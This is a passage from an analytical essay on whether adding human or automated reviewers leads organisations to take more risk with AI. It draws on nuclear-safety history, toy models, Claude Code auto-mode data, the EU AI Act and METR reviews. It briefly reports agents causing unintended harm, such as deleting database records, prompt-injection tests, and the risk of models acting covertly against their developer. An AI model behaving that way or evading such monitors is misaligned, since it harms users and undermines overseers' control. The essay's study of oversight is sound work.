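In the nuclear cases, the people who might have overcompensated were those who decided how to operate the weapons. With AI, their equivalents are the people in an organisation, such as a head of engineering or a hospital administrator, who decide how many outputs to produce, which tasks to give the AI system, how much it may do unprompted, and when to release its work. If Sagan's mechanism operates, adding a reviewer should push all four decisions towards more risk.

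An insurer that has AI draft 1,000 letters a week might increase that to 4,000. It might also give the AI disputed claims, not only routine ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes an argument very close to Sagan's about this decision to hand over new kinds of work. After surveying 41 policies, Green concluded that requiring a person to check an algorithm gives governments "a false sense of security" about adopting it.

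The insurer might also let the system pay small claims without waiting for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. An organisation that gains a reviewer may feel able to move from the first arrangement towards the last. This matters most for AI agents, which take so many actions during a long task that nobody can approve them all. A reviewer who checks an agent's finished work can't undo a payment it made along the way, so the extra check may leave some of the new risk uncovered, as the bombs' safety devices left the risk from plutonium uncovered.

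Finally, the insurer might release new kinds of letter after a one-week trial instead of a two-month one. It could even count its customers as another check. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), companies offering AI chat services already warn users that the system can make mistakes and recommend that they check important information. The people who check may then work outside the organisation that decides when to release, or for no organisation at all.

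This will happen only if fear of errors was holding the organisation back. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why with a simple model of an AI company. The company chooses C, a measure of how capable its AI is and how widely the company deploys it. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. If it avoids one, it gains C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI is than a catastrophe. The company does best by setting C to S − k.

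With k at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 leads the company to raise C from 1 to 3, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 61 to 47 per cent. If 3 is the most it can usefully deploy, raising S again from 4 to 8 leaves C at 3, and the chance rises to 69 per cent. In this example, more safety work increases the risk of catastrophe until the company is deploying all it usefully can, after which it reduces the risk.

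Competition can make overcompensation worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which rival companies use a safety breakthrough to build more capable but riskier systems, which can cancel its whole safety benefit. Companies already at the limit of performance can't do this, so the breakthrough makes them safer. An extra reviewer, if competent, should therefore help most at a reckless company and is most likely to backfire at a moderately careful one.

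### An invented example

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a week, 20 of which contain a serious error. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 4 get through. If the company adds a second reviewer who is equally good and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, an average of 0.8 errors a week get through.

Encouraged by this, managers raise production to 4,000 outputs a week and include harder tasks, on which the system makes more mistakes. The error rate rises to 4 per cent, so there are 160 errors. The first reviewer misses 32 of them and the second misses 6.4 of those 32, so more errors get through than when there was only one reviewer.

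| | Errors made each week | Missed by the first reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 1,000 outputs | 20 | 4 | – |
| Two independent reviewers, 1,000 outputs | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Two independent reviewers, 4,000 harder outputs | 160 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Two reviewers with shared blind spots, 1,000 outputs | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Two reviewers with shared blind spots, 4,000 harder outputs | 160 | 32 | 16 |

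Neither reviewer has become less careful, so this is not shirking. By the break-even formula, the second reviewer made the process five times safer, but the company's exposure rose eightfold because it produced four times as many outputs at twice the error rate.

The last two rows assume that the second reviewer catches only half of what the first missed, which is plausible. If two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of errors, this happens when the correlation between what they catch is about 0.38. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 for different pairs of six AI systems that looked for errors planted in astrophysics papers. Human reviewers might overlap more or less, but zero overlap isn't a safe assumption.

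A manager who watches the error rate could easily miss the rise in the number of errors reaching customers. If the reviewers are independent, the share of released outputs containing a serious error falls from about 0.4 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, even though more errors get through in total. If the reviewers have the same blind spots, the rate stays at about 0.4 per cent, while four times as many errors reach customers.

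### What to record

A company that finds more errors getting past its reviewers than it expected can't tell from the count alone what went wrong. In 2004 NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that each of the many reviewers had relied on the others. But they could also have missed the error for the same reason, if they all worked from the same drawings.

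Even a reviewer who isn't lazy may have good reason to stop checking once a second reviewer is added. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person would spend checking an AI draft. In his example, an error that escapes takes ten hours to put right, and checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain one. To extend his example, suppose a second reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors the first misses, and each catch takes ten minutes. A miss by the first reviewer then takes their employer about two hours to deal with on average, and the threshold rises above 4 per cent. If 2 per cent of drafts contained an error, the first reviewer would sensibly stop checking, leaving the company with one reviewer again.

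The table shows what an organisation could record and what each mechanism predicts after it adds a reviewer.

| Record | Overcompensation | Shirking | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs, kinds of task, freedom given to the AI, time before release | More outputs, harder tasks, more freedom or earlier release | No change | No change |
| Each reviewer's catch rate on the same kinds of error | No change | Falls | No change |
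| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | No change | Falls | Low from the start |
| Errors that escape | Fall, then rise | Fall less than expected, or rise | Fall less than expected |

The time pattern in the last row comes from *Notes on risk compensation*. People usually take a while to respond to a safety improvement, and the system is safer until they do. A company that evaluated its second reviewer after a month could therefore reach a much more favorable conclusion than it would after a year.

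An organisation can measure catch rates by planting known errors among the outputs. Litvak (2026) did this with AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. An organisation could run the same test on its staff, scoring each person separately, to learn how many errors they catch and what kind they all miss. Planted errors may differ from real ones, so the organisation should also have someone audit a sample of released work without knowing who reviewed it.

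The best evidence of overcompensation would be a request that managers turned down as too risky and later approved because a second reviewer had arrived. Historians lack this kind of evidence for the armed bomber flights. A company could create such a record with little effort by writing down its planned volume before it adds the reviewer, then noting the reason for each later increase. Without this record, a company that had always meant to expand would look as if it had overcompensated.

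Larger organisations could add second reviewers to some teams several months before others and compare the teams' output. If they didn't tell the first reviewers, those reviewers would have no reason to shirk, and any rise in volume would have to come from the managers.

One mechanism can set off another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. In the invented example, giving every output as much attention as before would take nearly 8,000 checks a week instead of 1,000. If the company didn't hire enough people to do them, its catch rates would fall, and it could blame its reviewers for a problem its managers had caused. To avoid that mistake, it should record how long each check takes.

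### Where the analogy is weak

The biggest difference is that AI errors are common and often visible. Commanders could fly for ten years without learning whether their safety devices worked. The company in the example would expect about 64 escaped errors in ten weeks, up from 40 with one reviewer, an increase that would be hard to attribute to luck. Managers who see it can cut back, so overcompensation may correct itself.

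That depends on the errors coming to light. If customers noticed only a quarter of them, the comparison would be 16 against 10, which could be chance. Rare errors are much harder to measure. By a statistical rule that Lijo uses, it takes about 30,000 audits without finding a certain kind of error to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one output in 10,000 contains it. At 4,000 outputs a week, the company would have to audit everything for seven and a half weeks. For common mistakes, the company is in a much better position than a commander, but for a rare disaster its position may be nearly as bad.

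A second reviewer also costs money on every output, whereas a bomb's safety switch costs almost nothing extra per flight. If an organisation starts checking everything twice without adding reviewers, it will probably have to produce less. Overcompensation is more likely where management hires more staff or reviewers have time to spare.

It is also unclear how many organisations were holding back. In the comments on *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader doubted that AI developers were showing much restraint. The author largely agreed but expected this to change as AI became more dangerous. A hospital that fears lawsuits may be more cautious. The prediction therefore applies better to cautious users of AI than to those already using it as much as possible.

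Finally, companies often add reviewers so that they can handle more volume. The company in the example gets four times as much work done for 60 per cent more escaped errors, which could be a good trade if the errors are cheap to fix. A nuclear detonation, by contrast, can't be fixed. As with Eisenhower's approval of the armed flights, accepting the trade is a mistake only if the managers would have refused it had they seen the real numbers.

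### What an organisation could do

The simplest remedy is to set limits before adding the reviewer. Managers would write down the number of outputs, the permitted tasks, what the AI may do without approval and how long they test before release. They would keep to these limits until they had measured how well the two reviewers work together. *Notes on risk compensation* similarly suggests that AI policy raise safety and cap capabilities at the same time.

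The company can then use measurements to set the new limit on output. The limit is the number of escaped errors it will tolerate, divided by the product of the AI's error rate and the share of errors that both reviewers miss. If it tolerates 4 a week, two independent reviewers would let it produce 5,000 easy outputs or 2,500 hard ones. With shared blind spots, the limits fall to 2,000 and 1,000. In that case, moving to harder tasks would use up the second reviewer's entire benefit, leaving no room to increase output.

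Managers could also approve each new use as if the second reviewer didn't exist. The extra check would then remain a reserve, whereas the shuttle's secondary O-ring had stopped being one. This rule would often be too strict, since a second check does make some additional tasks reasonable. Green proposes a more flexible rule that requires a government agency, before using an algorithm, to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

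Evidence about human review has to concern actual reviewers in their working conditions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgment. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough time, expertise and authority. On Sagan's account, a reviewer who lacks these could be worse than none, because people may take more risk when they believe a backup is in place.

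If testing shows that the reviewers share blind spots, each could work from different information. Downer describes US Navy navigators who find a ship's position both by satellite and by taking bearings on landmarks. Likewise, one reviewer might check an AI-written report against its sources while the other recalculates its figures from the raw data.

Regulators who want more human review face the same choice as managers. A rule that only requires a second reviewer leaves a company free to quadruple its output. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the AI less safe, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists can benefit everyone because they commit each side to meeting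 them. The model doesn't include reviewers, but it is a reason to regulate the people who decide how to use AI as well as the people who check its outputs.

Limits on AI output can also fail because people get around them. Norman adds this as a fourth problem to Sagan's three, noting that dedicated workers prop open locked doors or write down passwords when safety rules get in their way. Staff with a deadline and a weekly cap on AI output might use the system through a personal account, where nobody reviews anything. They would have less reason to do this if managers promised to revisit the cap on a fixed date, once the test results are in.

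## Is there evidence of this in AI use so far?

There is some evidence that people give AI systems more freedom when they feel safer, but hardly any that an added human check causes this. An experiment could test it by giving only some people an extra check and comparing what each group then lets an AI system do. Instead, studies of human oversight often measure how well people check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, for example, argues that supervising an agent wears down the abilities a supervisor needs. That is relevant to shirking and fatigue, but it doesn't address whether managers hand over more work because a supervisor is there.

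The most useful data come from programming, because coding agents can record which actions a user approves and which they refuse.

### What programmers let agents do

Until recently, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file, unless they switched on automatic approval. Anthropic studied how the use of automatic approval changed with experience, and its account appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and people with 750 or more used it over 40 per cent of the time.

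Anthropic thought the gradual rise suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". That is consistent with Sagan's argument, but nobody had given these users a new safeguard, so their trust presumably came from watching the agent work. Some may always have wanted to skip the approvals and only later learned how. Users who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it, which would make the remaining experienced users more trusting as a group even if no individual had changed.

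Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they tended to step in when something seemed unusual. They had moved from approving every action to watching and intervening. A nervous organisation might make the same shift, from "in the loop" to "on the loop", after hiring another reviewer. Perhaps the users accepted automatic approval because they knew they could interrupt. If so, this would be mild overcompensation, since they kept supervising. The study can't show this, because every user could interrupt from the start.

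The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while a typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. If that is right, many users were holding back, and overcompensation requires that at least some of them were. But Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in believing that its customers are too cautious.

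The growth of AI coding is weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled after late 2025. Better models would have produced similar growth whether or not anyone was checking the code, so the figure doesn't help test Sagan's argument.

### An automatic check that lets agents run longer

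In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. A separate program now checks each action before the agent takes it, allowing safe ones and blocking those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on how well people check approval requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per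 cent after 50 or more requests, so tiredness or habit seems to have played a part.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than they would at work. But real users approve 97 per cent of the requests they see. They look harder at plans and reject 39 per cent of them.

The same experiment provides a rare measurement of how much a person adds to another check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. A company that required both checks would have let 110 dangerous commands through instead of 116, while its managers could easily have believed they had two good safeguards.

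The evidence about risk-taking, as opposed to the quality of checking, comes from how people have used auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave an agent running for hours on a large task. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, uses it to run research agents overnight. Among business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes.

This is the closest the AI evidence comes to Sagan's mechanism, since people do more with a system after gaining a check on it. It is not direct evidence, however, because customers chose auto mode for themselves, and those who chose it may already have been the busiest.

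Auto mode also removes interruptions, which would speed people up even if it made nobody feel safer. The new check is a program that replaces a human check, so this case is only loosely related to adding more reviewers.

Even if the check caused the whole increase, the extra work would offset little of the gain. The table shows this offset, calculated as in the bomber example, with *m* set to 1.25 for the extra work. Its second row is based on sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model then judged which of them included serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database.

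| Measure | Manual approval | Auto mode | Times safer (k) | Benefit lost to 25% more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands let through in the experiment | 86.4% | 11.0% | 7.8 | 4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.6 | 15% |

The real offset could be larger, because a count of code changes leaves out their size and how much access the agent had. Someone who used to watch an agent edit a test file and now leaves it running unattended overnight with access to the company's database has raised the exposure by far more than a quarter. Flagged sessions are also a small part of all use, and if auto mode led to many more flagged sessions, the total harm could rise while the percentage fell. On these figures, though, exposure would have to grow about 2.6 times to cancel the benefit, and nothing Anthropic reports suggests growth on that scale.

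Many users had also been taking the risk before auto mode arrived. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips every approval request, and 62 per cent of users had either tried that mode or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue. These people took more risk because the check annoyed them, not because it reassured them, much as Norman's dedicated workers prop open locked doors. For them, auto mode adds a check where there was none, and they could give the agent little more freedom than it already had.

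Anthropic could run a much better test with data it already has. It changed the default for individuals and teams on 14 August but let large companies keep choosing for a while. For both groups, it could compare how long people let agents run and what access they gave them before and after that date, to see whether the check itself changed what people attempted.

### Two people to confirm a face

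Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires redundant human review in one situation, remote biometric identification. This means picking a person out of a crowd or a database, for example by matching camera footage against stored photographs. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The two can work for the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. Where EU or national lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

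The rule isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, a change also described in the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rule therefore provides no evidence yet about overcompensation, because nobody has had a legally required second checker to rely on.

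Its wording leaves room for overcompensation. It controls what happens after a match but doesn't limit the number of searches, so an organisation could fully comply while searching ten times as often. The second checker may also add less than lawmakers hope. Searching a large database tends to produce mistaken matches between people who look alike, and two checkers comparing the same pair of faces could easily make the same mistake.

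But the Act also limits exposure directly. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Showing that the two-person rule made lawmakers more permissive would require evidence from the negotiations that some of them would otherwise have insisted on a wider ban. Researchers could eventually use the exemptions as a test too, by comparing the number of searches in countries that apply the rule to their police with the number in countries that exempt them.

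### A human decision to launch

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge does not cover the use of AI in the steps before that decision, such as sorting sensor data, judging whether a warning is real or drawing up response options.

The way officials present these uses may be evidence that the pledge makes them easier to accept. In an October 2024 speech, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, argued that AI would improve commanders' decisions but insisted that it must never make those decisions for them. Promising that a human will make the final decision answers the most obvious objection to using AI earlier in the process. White reasoned similarly in 1958, when he treated the power to recall bombers as a reason to launch them on an uncertain warning.

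This is consistent with Sagan's argument but is only weak evidence for it. Armed forces want AI in nuclear command because it may save minutes when there are very few, and they would want it even without a pledge to keep humans in control. As with airborne alert, stronger evidence would be a use of AI that officials had rejected as too dangerous and then approved because a human would make the final decision.

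The pledge would also protect less than it seems to if the human depended on the AI for information. In 1980, officers who compared screens across command posts would have seen copies of the same error. A president who sees only what an AI system has selected and summarised is in much the same position, and would have only minutes to notice a mistake.

### Releasing a model that Anthropic had held back

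The clearest recent case of a company relaxing its caution after adding safeguards is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

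These safeguards are mostly automated, so the case is only an analogy for stacked human review. In one respect, though, it fits Sagan's argument better than the bomber flights do, because there is a record that Anthropic withheld wide access it judged too dangerous, then added protection and allowed wide access to a similar model. Trust in the safeguards was probably necessary for that decision, but it may not have been sufficient, since the two months in between also gave the selected organisations time to repair their software.

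This was a mistake if Anthropic would not have released the model had it known how well the safeguards worked and what they left uncovered. The decision looks more reasonable than the Challenger launch, because Anthropic had named a specific danger and built its safeguards against it, whereas Thiokol's managers relied on a ring that their own engineers had warned about. But access expanded from a limited set of organisations to anyone who wanted an account, so the safeguards had to be very good to keep the risk of misuse near its earlier level. The case is consistent with overcompensation, but nobody outside the company can say more without the most important figure, the share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards.

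A review from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, shows how a company could overrate its safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered a different danger, that a model might cause catastrophic harm by acting against its developer's wishes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or training. They doubted that their methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight, since they worked only from the company's internal report.

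If the models couldn't have done much damage anyway, a good record is weak evidence that the safeguards work, just as a few hundred flights without a crash gave the Air Force little information about its bombs. Managers who credited the safeguards might then give the next model more freedom just when it had become able to do serious damage. Anthropic's data on auto mode contain a small example of how a safeguard can get too much credit. Testers tried 720 times to trick each of three Claude models with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent was reading, and none of the attacks succeeded with auto mode on. But attacks on these models had succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without such a check, so the check probably explains little of that result.

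Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues both that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that most kinds of catastrophic harm would probably be mitigated, so its case does not rest on safeguards alone. One limitation it lists is that the models might be more capable of covert action than Anthropic believes.

That limitation is becoming more important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after the group had much fuller access to company data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Neither review examined whether managers gave the models more freedom because they trusted the safeguards, so neither shows whether overcompensation occurred.
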